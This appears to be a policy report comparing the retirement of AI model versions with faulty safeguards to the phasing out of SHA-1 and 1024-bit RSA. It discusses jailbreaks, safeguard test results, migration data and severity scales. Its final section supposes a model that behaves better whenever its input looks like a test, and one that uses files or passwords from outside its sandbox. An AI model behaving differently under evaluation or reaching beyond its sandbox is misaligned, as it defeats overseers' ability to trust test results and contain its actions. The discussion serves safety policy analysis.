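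There is little public evidence that developers add such repairs to old versions still on sale. Anthropic may have done so without announcing it, but its account of the June repair describes the new classifier only for Fable 5, even though its tests had shown that five older Claude models could write the same demonstration code. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of those five. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that the behaviour was low-risk, but it also means that a determined person could still get most of what the repair blocked from another Claude model.

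Anthropic had unusually strong reasons to repair Fable 5. It was the company's newest public model, nobody could use it, and the government was waiting for an answer. Anthropic had also doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before the launch by moving staff from other teams. After the suspension it began a programme for outside researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, set up a team to watch for serious reports around the clock, and started work with other companies on a scale for judging their severity.

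Developers seldom give an old version this much attention. In August, reporters found that Opus 4.6 would write sexually explicit material. A classifier could plausibly have caught this fault, because such text is usually easy to recognise from the answer alone. But a developer has less reason to spend money on a version it expects to retire within months, and customers who depend on a repair cannot force one. A public commitment to retire the version if the repair is not ready by a set date would give the developer a stronger reason to do the work.

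## Whether notice makes users move, and what moving costs

A long notice period helps customers only if they use it to move. If most of them wait until the old version stops working, the extra months help them very little and leave everyone else exposed to the fault for longer. Most website owners gave up SHA-1 before browsers refused it, but in the counts made so far, most software that depends on AI models changes over only after the old model has shut down.

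### Websites before the cutoffs

When Firefox 32 dropped its first 1024-bit root keys in September 2014, the security company Rapid7 counted the websites that still depended on them. Its Project Sonar scans the public internet every week and records the certificates that sites send. Rapid7 combined about 150 scans, some of them from the University of Michigan, and searched the certificate chains of roughly 20 million websites for the keys Mozilla was removing. *107,000 web sites no longer trusted by Mozilla* (jnickel, 2014) reports 107,535 affected sites, about half a percent of those searched.

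Most of those sites were already triggering warnings in all major browsers, because 76,185 of the certificates had expired by 25 August, according to Threatpost. More than 13,000 had expired in July alone, nearly all of them Vodafone's. Mozilla's change caused a new error on the remaining sites, about 31,000, whose certificates were due to expire within a year anyway.

A developer could overestimate the effect of a retirement in the same way by counting every customer whose software is set to use the old version. Some of that software may no longer run, or may have failed long ago without anyone minding. Counting the requests that still arrive gives a better estimate.

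More reminders would probably not have made many of the remaining site owners switch. In *Second phase of removing 1024-bit roots*, a record of Mozilla's next round of removals, Wilson wrote that Symantec had been asking customers to switch for quite a while and that many had not responded. Mozilla tested about 200,000 secure sites and found 25 that would break. A colleague checked the first ten, which all seemed to have four- or five-year certificates from 2010. Mozilla postponed the removal from Firefox 32 to Firefox 36. A later check of the million most popular sites found 27 that would stop working, few enough for Wilson to ask Symantec to contact each owner.

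Some site owners did not need to do anything. If a site's own key was already 2048 bits long and only the certificates above it were weak, Firefox could use a stronger intermediate certificate that Symantec supplied and Mozilla built into the browser. These owners were in much the same position as customers who reach a model through an alias.

SHA-1 was on far more websites, and several organisations tracked its decline. Kario (2015), in *TLS scan results for March 2015*, reported that SHA-1's share of valid certificates on popular sites had fallen from 68% in December to 48.2%, below half for the first time. By the middle of 2016, the same series of scans put it at 3.6%. Mozilla's *Phasing Out SHA-1 on the Public Web* (2016) reported that SHA-1's share of Firefox connections fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October.

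Figures from companies in the certificate business vary much more. AffirmTrust's *SHA-1 Deprecation 2017* says that 2.5% of certificates found online in November 2016 used SHA-1, but gives no source. The same month, InfoQ quoted the security firm Venafi as saying that 35% of 11 million websites used SHA-1 certificates. Venafi acknowledged that the most popular sites had mostly switched, so its sample must have included many obscure ones, and it may have counted certificates that browsers would have rejected for other reasons. Netcraft, which surveys the web every month, found that 1.0% of more than 13 million certificates used SHA-1 in January 2017, according to the PKI Consortium's *2017* (2017).

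| Date | Measure | SHA-1 share |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Valid certificates on popular sites | 68% |
| March 2015 | Valid certificates on popular sites | 48.2% |
| May 2016 | Firefox connections | 3.5% |
| June to July 2016 | Valid certificates on popular sites | 3.6% |
| October 2016 | Firefox connections | 0.8% |
| November 2016 | Certificates online (AffirmTrust, no source) | 2.5% |
| November 2016 | 11 million websites (Venafi) | 35% |
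| January 2017 | 13 million certificates (Netcraft) | 1.0% |

Softpedia reported that when Firefox's ban reached all users in February 2017, Mozilla expected it to affect less than 0.1% of web traffic. So nearly all the sites that people visited had moved in time. It is unclear how much of this was due to the notice, because after January 2016, owners who renewed a certificate got one with SHA-256 whether or not they had heard of the deadline.

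The deadline also gave CAs a reason to cheat. The PKI Consortium's review of 2016 describes how the CA WoSign backdated SHA-1 certificates so that they seemed to comply with the ban on issuing them. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom, a CA that WoSign had quietly bought.

### Deadlines that nobody enforced

Industrial equipment shows that people can keep using an old method after notice if nobody refuses it. Factory machines and other devices exchange data through a protocol called OPC UA, and its settings that rely on SHA-1 have been deprecated since 2017. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) describes seven months of weekly internet scans that collected 4,296 certificates from such devices. About half of them, 2,174, were SHA-1 certificates created after the deprecation, including 1,923 from 2019 or later.

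The scans also recorded 84 devices replacing a certificate, when switching to SHA-256 would have been easiest. Only seven moved off SHA-1, and one went back to it from SHA-256. All the new certificates were self-signed rather than issued by a CA, so there was no CA to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates and no browser maker to reject the ones operators made themselves.

Even obvious danger doesn't always make people hurry. In April 2014 researchers revealed Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read parts of a web server's memory, possibly including the site's private key. Owners of affected sites had to assume their keys had been stolen and replace their certificates. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) found that weeks later, owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable extended validation certificates and had not revoked 88% of them. These certificates involve extra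 identity checks, and careful companies tend to buy them. The sites kept working, so owners who did nothing noticed no difference.

A pinned model version is more like these cases than like SHA-1 on the web, because it keeps working until the developer shuts it down.

### Software after a model shuts down

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for evidence of what customers do. Kim looked at the short messages that programmers usually attach to commits, and selected commits from 2024 to September 2026 whose messages combined the name of a retired model or service with a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Kim could match 5,139 of these commits to a retirement listed by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those concerned a model or service that had already shut down.

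A search like this picks up many irrelevant commits, so two researchers separately read a sample of 300 matches. They judged only 62% to be real moves away from the retired model. The rest included updates to lists of available models and commits that mentioned the name for other reasons. These false matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, which made customers look more punctual than they were. Kim corrected for this by weighting each group of matches according to how many in the sample were genuine. The share of moves that came after the shutdown rose from 72% to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

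Half of the moves came more than 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late moves, 9% came within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Kim also found 85 projects that had been through at least two retirements. They were late 73% of the time at both the first retirement and later ones, but their typical delay fell from 45 days to 22.

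A late commit does not always mean that a product was broken. The two readers classed 40% of the genuine late moves as repairs to working products, 45% as apparently planned changes that mentioned no failure, and 14% as only tidying up a list. Some of these projects may have stopped using the old model in time and cleaned up their code later, and others may not have been in use at all. If the sample is representative, about a third of all the moves were repairs to something that had failed.

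The true position may be worse, because a project whose owner never replaced the model leaves no commit to find. It may also be better, because many public GitHub projects were written by one person in their spare time and have no paying users, while companies with private code and paying customers may plan ahead more. Kim's finding about popular projects counts only slightly against this second possibility, because popular GitHub projects still differ from companies such as banks.

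### Lateness and the length of notice

Kim estimates that 89% of moves were late after Anthropic's notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with 66% for OpenAI, which usually gives more time, and 64% for Google. Users of OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building chat assistants, had a full year and were the most punctual, with only 13% or 14% moving late.

Kim fitted a curve to the relation between notice and lateness. The curve works with odds, the number of late moves divided by the number on time. At 89% late, the odds are 0.89 ÷ 0.11, or about 8.1. Kim's coefficient is −1.36 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the notice period, so multiplying the notice by about 2.7 cuts the odds by 74%. Starting from 89% late at 60 days, the odds after a notice of *d* days are

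odds = 8.1 × (*d* ÷ 60)^−1.36

For 180 days, this gives odds of 1.8, or about 65% late. For 365 days, it gives 0.69, or about 41%. The table shows the curve alongside the late shares for individual retirements, which are not corrected for false matches.

| Notice | What retired | Late moves, uncorrected | Late moves on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | Five Claude retirements | 79–97% | 85–89% |
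| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 77% |
| 179–183 days | Four OpenAI retirements | 59–97% | 64–65% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o realtime preview | 71% | 56% |
| 365 days | Assistants API | 14% | 41% |

The curve overstates the benefit of six months' notice. Across the four OpenAI retirements in that row combined, 81% of moves were late, compared with 86% for the five Claude retirements with around 60 days' notice, so tripling the notice seems to have made little difference. Most of the slope comes from the Assistants API, and across 13 retirements the link between notice and lateness just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

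The Assistants API is also an odd case. Its users had to rewrite the parts of their software that dealt with the service, rather than just change a model's name, and Kim suggests that this may have made them plan ahead. OpenAI also shut it down on 26 August 2026, only about a month before Kim's data ends. If its late users turn up at the same rate as late users of everything else, Kim had seen only about 27% of them. The late share would then rise from 14% to about 38%, which is still the lowest in the table.

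Changing a shutdown date seems to have little effect on when users move. Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash an "earliest" shutdown date at release, later set a firm date of 31 March 2026, and in early March postponed it to 1 June. Kim counted a steady 23 to 29 moves a week from February to July, with only a small dip after the postponement and no rush in June. By contrast, the first week after three of Anthropic's short-notice retirements brought 25 times the usual number of fixes. Kim could not tell whether this difference arose because Google wound the model down gradually or because the projects in the sample depended on it less.

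The short notices were nearly all Anthropic's and the long ones OpenAI's, so these comparisons are between companies as much as between notice periods, and the companies' customers may differ in other ways. A year of firm notice probably helps, but there is only weak evidence that six months is much better than two.

### What a move involves

Most of the changes Kim found were small. In the usual case, where the software just sends instructions to a model and uses the answer, the programmer changed two files and added six lines. The work increased quickly for more complex software.

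| Type of application | Commits | Median files changed | Median lines added | Late, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends instructions only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Model uses tools or acts as an agent | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Model looks things up in stored documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned model | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

Adding six lines seldom takes long, so difficulty cannot be the main reason so many people were late. Some plainly did not know about the retirement. In several commit messages, programmers said they had learned of it from an error. Kim points out that a company's warning email goes to whoever created the account, who may be a contractor. In 94% of cases the model's name was in the program itself, where nobody would see it without looking.

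Kim suggests including the warning in every response from a deprecated model and making programmers' automated checks fail before the shutdown date. The model's developer could also schedule brief outages, as First Data and GitHub did for SHA-1. If inattention is the main problem, these measures may work better than another four months of notice, without prolonging anyone's exposure to a faulty safeguard.

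They would also help with failures that nobody notices. The software had hidden the error in 14 (about 8%) of the 180 genuine moves that Kim's readers examined. Some programs showed an apology or switched to a demonstration mode. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was gone.

Counting lines also leaves out the work of checking that the new model works. Only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned a test suite or any other evaluation, so most programmers seem to have changed the model's name in the code and relied on the new model to behave like the old one. New models often behave slightly differently. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe two forced moves at their company, Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries. Each question takes 33 model calls on average.

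Tursio had built the software on GPT-4-32k, which passed all of its tests. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. A customer might not spot the failures. For example, the newer models referred to database columns that did not exist and misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.5-preview also added comments that the rest of the software could not read. Tursio rewrote its instructions to spell out what the old model had inferred, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. To prepare for the next move, Tursio then built another 110 test questions from its customers' real use.

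OpenAI had given a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32k, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. But in April 2025, nearly two months before GPT-4-32k was due to shut down, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.5-preview would shut down only five weeks after GPT-4-32k. Tursio had to redo much of the work. It had taken a risk, since preview models come with less notice, but its case shows that a long notice period helps less if the replacement will soon be retired too.

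Larger companies face the same work repeatedly. Verint, which sells more than a dozen products that use language models, has had to replace a retiring model about once every 12 months, according to Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. Their example, which ran on Claude 3 Haiku, is a service that answers questions for call-centre staff in 5.3 million chats a month across six regions.

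Verint started with 11 candidates that had passed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability. Two could not reliably produce answers in the format its software needed, three were not clearly more accurate than the old model, and one was too slow. Three people graded 146 answers together to check how far they could trust an automatic grader, and the company used that grader for the rest. It chose Qwen3-32B, with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. Qwen3-32B was 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku, and it was cheaper and faster.

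The move therefore left Verint with a better product. The old instructions worked surprisingly well on the new models, and several attempts to improve them made little difference. Most of the cost was in testing, which Casey and colleagues call "prohibitively expensive" to do entirely by hand when migration windows are short. Unless a company keeps its tests to reuse the following year, it has to start from nothing each time or skip the testing.

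Owners of fine-tuned models had the most to redo. Their projects added a median of 693 lines, though this figure is approximate because Kim found only 62 such projects. Those who rely on OpenAI's fine-tuning platform will soon be unable to redo the work there.

Replacing a certificate was much simpler than this for most websites, because the new certificate did the same job as the old one and the website itself didn't change. The site managers who complained to Google in 2014 objected to hours of dull work on dozens of servers. The expensive cases were those where equipment had to be replaced, such as payment terminals. Even so, the industry was tired of the changes. In its 2016 review, the PKI Consortium hoped that CAs and browser makers would not put certificate owners through more changes like those of the previous six years. Verint's customers may face a change of that sort every year.

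Few customers leave over it, though. Only 8% of the commits that named the new model switched to a different company. Another 16% added a second company's model and kept the first. Projects that had broken were no more likely to leave than those that had not. Kim concludes that a developer would lose few customers by giving longer notice, and that those customers would get weeks more of working service. The 8% figure also suggests that most customers would not go to a rival if a developer retired a faulty version, which weakens the developer's excuse for not retiring it. But these were routine retirements, and people might react differently if a developer cut the notice short.

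### Putting a price on extra notice

An example with invented numbers shows when a longer notice period is worth having. Suppose 10,000 applications use a model version with a faulty safeguard, and each one that moves late costs its owner $500 in lost service and rushed repairs.

On Kim's curve, 60 days' notice leaves 89% of the applications late and 180 days leaves about 65%. The longer notice would spare roughly 2,400 owners the $500, or about $1.2 million in total, but it would also keep the faulty version running for another 120 days. The extra notice is therefore worthwhile only if the fault does less than about $10,000 of harm a day, or $1 per application.

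The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. The late shares for individual retirements fell by only about 5 points between 60 and 180 days. Using that figure reduces the saving to $250,000 and the threshold to about $2,100 a day. If only the 40% of late moves that were repairs cost anything, the original threshold drops to about $4,000 a day. But $500 per late move would be far too low for a service like Verint's. At $5,000, the threshold would be $100,000 a day.

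The harm is even harder to estimate than the saving. Rare but serious misuse can cause high average daily damage even if nothing happens on most days. For example, a fault with a one in 10,000 chance each day of causing $100 million of damage would reach the $10,000 threshold. The harm from a fault like the one in Claude Opus 4.6, which let users obtain sexual text, would be much harder to express in dollars.

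The calculation is only an illustration, and it assumes that longer notice makes people move earlier, which Kim's data cannot establish. It also adds together different people's money, since customers get the $1.2 million and the people harmed by the fault pay for it. A developer that hears mainly from its customers will tend to choose the longer notice even when it costs more in total.

### A signature scheme that nobody used yet

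Withdrawal can be very quick when nobody has to move. HAWK was a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026 it was one of nine candidates to reach the third round of NIST's review of possible future standards. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) says that many people saw it as a successor to Falcon, which NIST had chosen earlier.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) disclosed an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model had found it in about 60 hours. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day (The Hacker News, 2026).

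The attack was not a practical threat to the versions of HAWK meant for real use. It could recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a target for researchers. For HAWK-512, the smallest version meant for use, it cut the estimated work from 2^150 basic operations to 2^108, which is still far out of reach. NIST rates 1024-bit RSA at only 80 bits. The two scales are not quite the same, but the weakened HAWK-512 was probably stronger than the 1024-bit RSA keys that browsers kept accepting until 2016.

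HAWK's designers could have repaired it by doubling the size of its keys, but they decided that this would make it uncompetitive with the other candidates, since small keys were part of its appeal. Website owners with 1024-bit certificates and the browser makers who would have cut them off did not have the same freedom to walk away, because more people depended on 1024-bit RSA. How badly each method was broken had little to do with this difference.

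Acting on a fault in a model's safeguards is presumably least disruptive before release, when the burden of a delay falls almost entirely on the developer. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so few customers can have built much on it. If the same fault were found after a year on sale, thousands of customers would have written their instructions around that version, and perhaps trained their own models on top of it.

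Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, so they had at least four weeks to check it and think about repairs before the public knew. A developer that learns privately of a faulty safeguard could similarly test a repair and contact its largest customers before it announces a retirement date.

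## How certain the defect is, and how much safer the replacement is

Retiring a model version immediately costs customers money, so a developer should be fairly sure that the old version is dangerous and that the new one is better. Browser makers had good evidence on both points. Cryptographers could estimate what an attack on SHA-1 or 1024-bit RSA would cost, and nobody seriously doubted that the replacements were stronger. AI developers seldom have such good evidence on either point.

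### The falling cost of a SHA-1 collision

A SHA-1 fingerprint is 160 bits long. If the function had no weakness, the best way to find a collision would be to compute fingerprints of different files until two matched. That would take about 2^80 attempts, the square root of the number of possible fingerprints, because each new file can match any of the earlier ones. Researchers describe an attack on SHA-1 by how much less work it takes than this.

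The timeline in *From Collisions to Chosen-Prefix Collisions* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2019) starts in February 2005, when Wang and colleagues described an attack on SHA-1 that needed 2^69 operations, about 2,000 times fewer than the design was meant to require. By November 2010, Marc Stevens had a method that needed about 2^61. Nobody had yet produced an actual collision.

In October 2015 Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin produced a "freestart" collision, which according to *MattockFS* (2017) took ten days on a cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). SHA-1 always starts from fixed internal values, but in a freestart collision the attacker chooses those values too, so the result does not give two real files with the same fingerprint. It did show that the hardest part of the attack was affordable. The research ended Symantec's attempt to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates through 2016 and led Google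 and Mozilla to consider earlier deadlines.

The first full collision followed in February 2017. Stevens's *First Collision for Full SHA 1* describes two PDF documents with the same fingerprint and different visible contents. The work took about 6,500 years of CPU time and 100 years of GPU time, spread over many machines. ComplexDiscovery's *SHA-1 Collision Attacks are Now Actually Practical and a Looming Danger* puts the cost at $110,000 in rented computing power and reports that the collision came three years earlier than cryptographers had expected.

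Three years later, Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, cut the price of an ordinary collision to $11,000. They also carried out the first chosen-prefix collision against SHA-1, a more powerful attack.

| Date | Result | Operations | Hardware or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Strength expected from the design | 2^80 | – |
| February 2005 | Theoretical collision | 2^69 | – |
| November 2010 | Theoretical collision | 2^61 | – |
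| October 2015 | Freestart collision | – | 64 GPUs for ten days |
| February 2017 | First full collision | 2^63.1 | About $110,000 |
| 2020 | Cheaper method for an ordinary collision | 2^61.2 | About $11,000 |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision | 2^63.4 | About $45,000 in theory; 900 GPUs for two months and $75,000 in practice |

The operation counts are not perfectly comparable. For example, Leurent and Peyrin put the 2017 attack at 2^64.7 when they measured it on GPUs. Dollar costs give a better idea of the scale. At the 2020 price per operation, an attack at SHA-1's full design strength would have cost about $5 billion, and Wang's 2005 attack about $2.5 million.

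People could also forecast these costs. In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier estimated that a collision would cost $2.77 million in rented computing that year and about $43,000 by 2021. The price fell somewhat faster, but the forecast was accurate enough to plan a withdrawal. Even so, Stevens thought one main reason companies were slow to replace SHA-1 was that finding an actual collision had seemed impractical for eleven years.

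All the original deadlines for SHA-1 fell before the first public collision in February 2017, although Microsoft enforced its own only afterwards.

### How a collision becomes a false certificate

The 2017 collision was not enough to forge a certificate. In an ordinary collision, both files begin with the same data and then differ in a block of random-looking data. Leurent and Peyrin explain that such attacks are hard to use against real systems because the attacker has little control over the colliding data. A forger needs two certificates that differ in meaningful ways, such as the owner's name.

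A chosen-prefix collision removes that limit. The attacker starts with any two beginnings, *P* and *P′*, and computes two endings, *M* and *M′*, so that

H(*P* ‖ *M*) = H(*P′* ‖ *M′*)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that one piece of data follows the other. If the attacker then adds the same data to the end of both files, their fingerprints stay equal.

Researchers first used this method to forge a CA certificate in 2008, against the older hash function MD5. Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, in *MD5 Considered Harmful Today*, point out that MD5 had been broken since 2004 and that a theoretical attack on CAs appeared in 2007, yet some CAs were still signing certificates with it. In a mailing-list post of the same name, Finney (2008) listed six of them. The team had collected 30,000 website certificates, of which about 9,000 used MD5, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. The attack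 went as follows:

1. The researchers predicted what RapidSSL would write at the start of its next certificate, including the serial number and dates. That gave them the first beginning. For the second, they wrote the start of a CA certificate in their own name.
2. A cluster of 200 PlayStation 3 games consoles computed the endings that made the two fingerprints match. In the harmless certificate, this data formed part of the public key, which looks random anyway.
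3. They ordered the harmless certificate for a website, and RapidSSL signed it.
4. They copied the signature onto the other certificate. It was valid there too, because RapidSSL had signed only the fingerprint.

RapidSSL signed a certificate that marked its owner as not a CA, but the forged certificate marked its owner as one. All common browsers accepted the forgery, so the researchers could have signed certificates for any website, including banks.

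Browser makers waited too long to drop MD5 but acted sooner on SHA-1. Leurent and Peyrin didn't carry out the equivalent attack on SHA-1 until 2020, almost three years after the main browsers stopped accepting it from websites. Their attack produced two encryption keys that had different owners' names but could share one signature. If browser makers had waited for proof that someone could forge a SHA-1 certificate, they would have started phasing out SHA-1 about six years later than Microsoft did.

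Ending issuance protected people well because an attacker has to get a CA to sign the harmless certificate. Once CAs stopped signing with SHA-1, an attacker who had not already prepared a forgery had almost no way to make one. Closing a faulty model version to new customers gives much less protection, because existing customers can keep sending it new requests that might exploit the fault.

### Factoring records

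The evidence against 1024-bit RSA was also a trend, but attackers have taken much longer to catch up with keys of that size. In December 2009, Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues factored RSA-768, a 768-bit number from a public challenge that had once offered prizes of up to $200,000, according to Scientific American. The factoring record then rose slowly until September 2026, when it rose twice in 16 days.

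| Number | Length in bits | Date of factoring |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 |
| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

Eric Lu factored RSA-260 (Gudipati, 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*). Cook calculates in *New RSA number factored* that a key of that length offers 74 bits of security, six fewer than NIST's figure for 1024-bit keys. Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, set the next record by factoring RSA-896 with Claude and idle GPUs, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Weis published the two prime factors in *RSA-896* (2026), so anyone can multiply them and check the result.

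*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, without needing a new mathematical method. The calculation took ten days and used about 30 GPU-years of computing time.

Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit key. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the subject, still gave 896 bits as the record on 1 December. The site also estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. It bases this on the general number field sieve, the best published method for numbers this large, whose cost for a number *N* grows roughly as

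exp(1.923 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3))

By the same formula, a 1024-bit key is only about 30 times harder to break than RSA-896. That would take about 900 GPU-years, or 300 days on the machines Weis used. The real figure could be higher, because the formula ignores memory and one stage of the calculation is difficult to share among many machines. But a government or large company could probably afford it. When NIST postponed its deadline in 2011, Barker and Roginsky thought a 1024-bit key was about a thousand times harder to break than the record at the time.

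Rumours began in October 2026, with some posts saying that AI companies had found a fast way to break RSA of any length. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) found no published method or demonstration. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had repeated the rumours, wrote that the breakthrough he had specific information about would not imminently endanger any encryption now in use.

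Firefox stopped accepting the last 1024-bit root key for websites in January 2016, and more than ten years later the public factoring record is still below 1024 bits. In hindsight, Mozilla could have waited much longer without any known attack, but waiting would have been risky because someone who secretly factored a certificate authority's key could have used it for years. The burden of moving early was also limited. Website owners had to replace their certificates sooner than necessary, but the new ones were stronger and did the same job.

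### Failure rates for AI safeguards

Testers can measure the strength of a model's refusals only by how often particular attacks succeed, or how little effort those attacks take, so the result depends on which attacks they try. Nobody can express that strength as a number of operations.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 54 models in its test for help with chemical weapons, and lists a chance of 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The company keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

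In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested four models to see how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

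A third measure gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines four public tests with a new one that uses common tricks for getting around refusals. A model that refused nearly everything would do very well in Gray Swan's chemical weapons test but lose marks on this measure.

FAR.AI's dollar figures most resemble the estimates for SHA-1, but they are less useful for setting a retirement date. An attacker who has forged one certificate with a hash collision must repeat most of the computation to forge another. Once someone finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, other people can copy it for almost nothing. The price of an attack on a model can therefore fall from thousands of dollars to almost nothing in a day, whereas the price of a SHA-1 collision fell gradually over years, which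 let Microsoft announce its deadline 38 months ahead. A developer usually has to count the time to retirement from the day it learns of the defect.

Showing that a safeguard fails is also much easier than showing that one works. In the reporters' test of Claude Opus 4.6, all ten direct requests for sexual material succeeded. If those requests were typical of their kind and independent, ten successes out of ten give 95% confidence that the true success rate is above 74%, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. To be equally confident that a newer version fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need 299 attempts without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kind of request tested.

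A developer needs very little evidence to establish that an old version has a fault. It needs far more to establish that the replacement is safe, and the replacement is often too new for anyone outside the company to have tested it much.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Knowing that a safeguard fails does not tell a developer how urgent the problem is. After the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reported that it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0, "Informational", to CJS-4, "Critical", and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on four criteria:

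- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds an expert up.
- **Breadth** is how many different tasks or targets the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
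- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, and one that a trusted researcher has kept confidential gets zero.

The four scores add up to a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It can raise the level if, for example, the fault will take a long time to fix, which could be true of a fault in an old version's weights. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of the other three scores.

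That rule applies to the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported, which preceded the first government-ordered suspension of an AI model. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration code. If so, the jailbreak added no capability and would be classed as informational.

Officials who thought the researchers had gained something new would have had to score the other criteria too. The technique had found several vulnerabilities, so it would have scored above zero for breadth. Its discoverability was probably low, because the researchers had not published it. Public accounts give too little detail about the method to judge how easily an attacker could have used it. The disagreement is about the first criterion, and the company with the most to gain from a low score ran the tests and drafted the scale.

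The example also shows that a safeguard failure need not be severe. The same document lists exploit development among the things Fable 5's classifiers should block, at least until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users. By that standard, the safeguard arguably failed when the model wrote exploit code, even if the code was useless to an attacker. The definition of a known-defective safeguard requires only that the failure be repeatable, so a developer that retired every version meeting it would sometimes force customers to migrate because of a trivial failure.

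Anthropic measures capability gain against whatever tools exist at the time of scoring. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before it became public in December 2021 would have scored highly, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

An old version's faults can therefore become less severe with age, while SHA-1's weakness only got worse. If attackers can get equally good help from another model, retiring the old version protects very few people. This is a reasonable argument for patience with a model that is well behind its rivals. But every developer could also use it to excuse faulty safeguards by pointing to everyone else's, and each model's rating would then be low even if their combined harm was large.

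*New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has since proposed a jailbreak rating system modelled on CVSS, the usual way of scoring software vulnerabilities. Its criteria are capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's.

A shared scale might settle some arguments about severity, but somebody still has to decide what to do about a given score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that developers listen to its reports but dispute how serious the faults are, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee that they will act. Browser makers did not leave it to CAs alone to decide when SHA-1 had become too weak.

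### Whether newer versions are safer

SHA-256 is so much stronger than SHA-1 that nobody needed to test the two side by side. Because its fingerprint is longer, finding a collision should take about 2^128 attempts, which is about 100 billion billion times the work of Leurent and Peyrin's fastest attack on SHA-1. SHA-256 mixes each block of a file in 64 steps, and *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) lists no collisions for versions with more than 31.

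Differences between AI models are tiny by comparison. Gray Swan's attack success rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon differ by a factor of four. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Those models come from different companies, but versions from the same company can also be so close that which one looks safer depends on the test.

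A large improvement in a test can still leave some doubt. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to stop software from affecting anything outside it, and deliberately leaves a gap to see whether the models use it. The old version uses files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the new one does so in 3%.

On those figures alone, a customer who let the old version work unsupervised on important systems would have a good reason to switch. But if the new version behaved better whenever its input looked like a test, it could score 3% in the sandbox and do worse elsewhere. SHA-256 did not carry this risk, because a hash function computes the same output for a given input whether or not someone is testing it.

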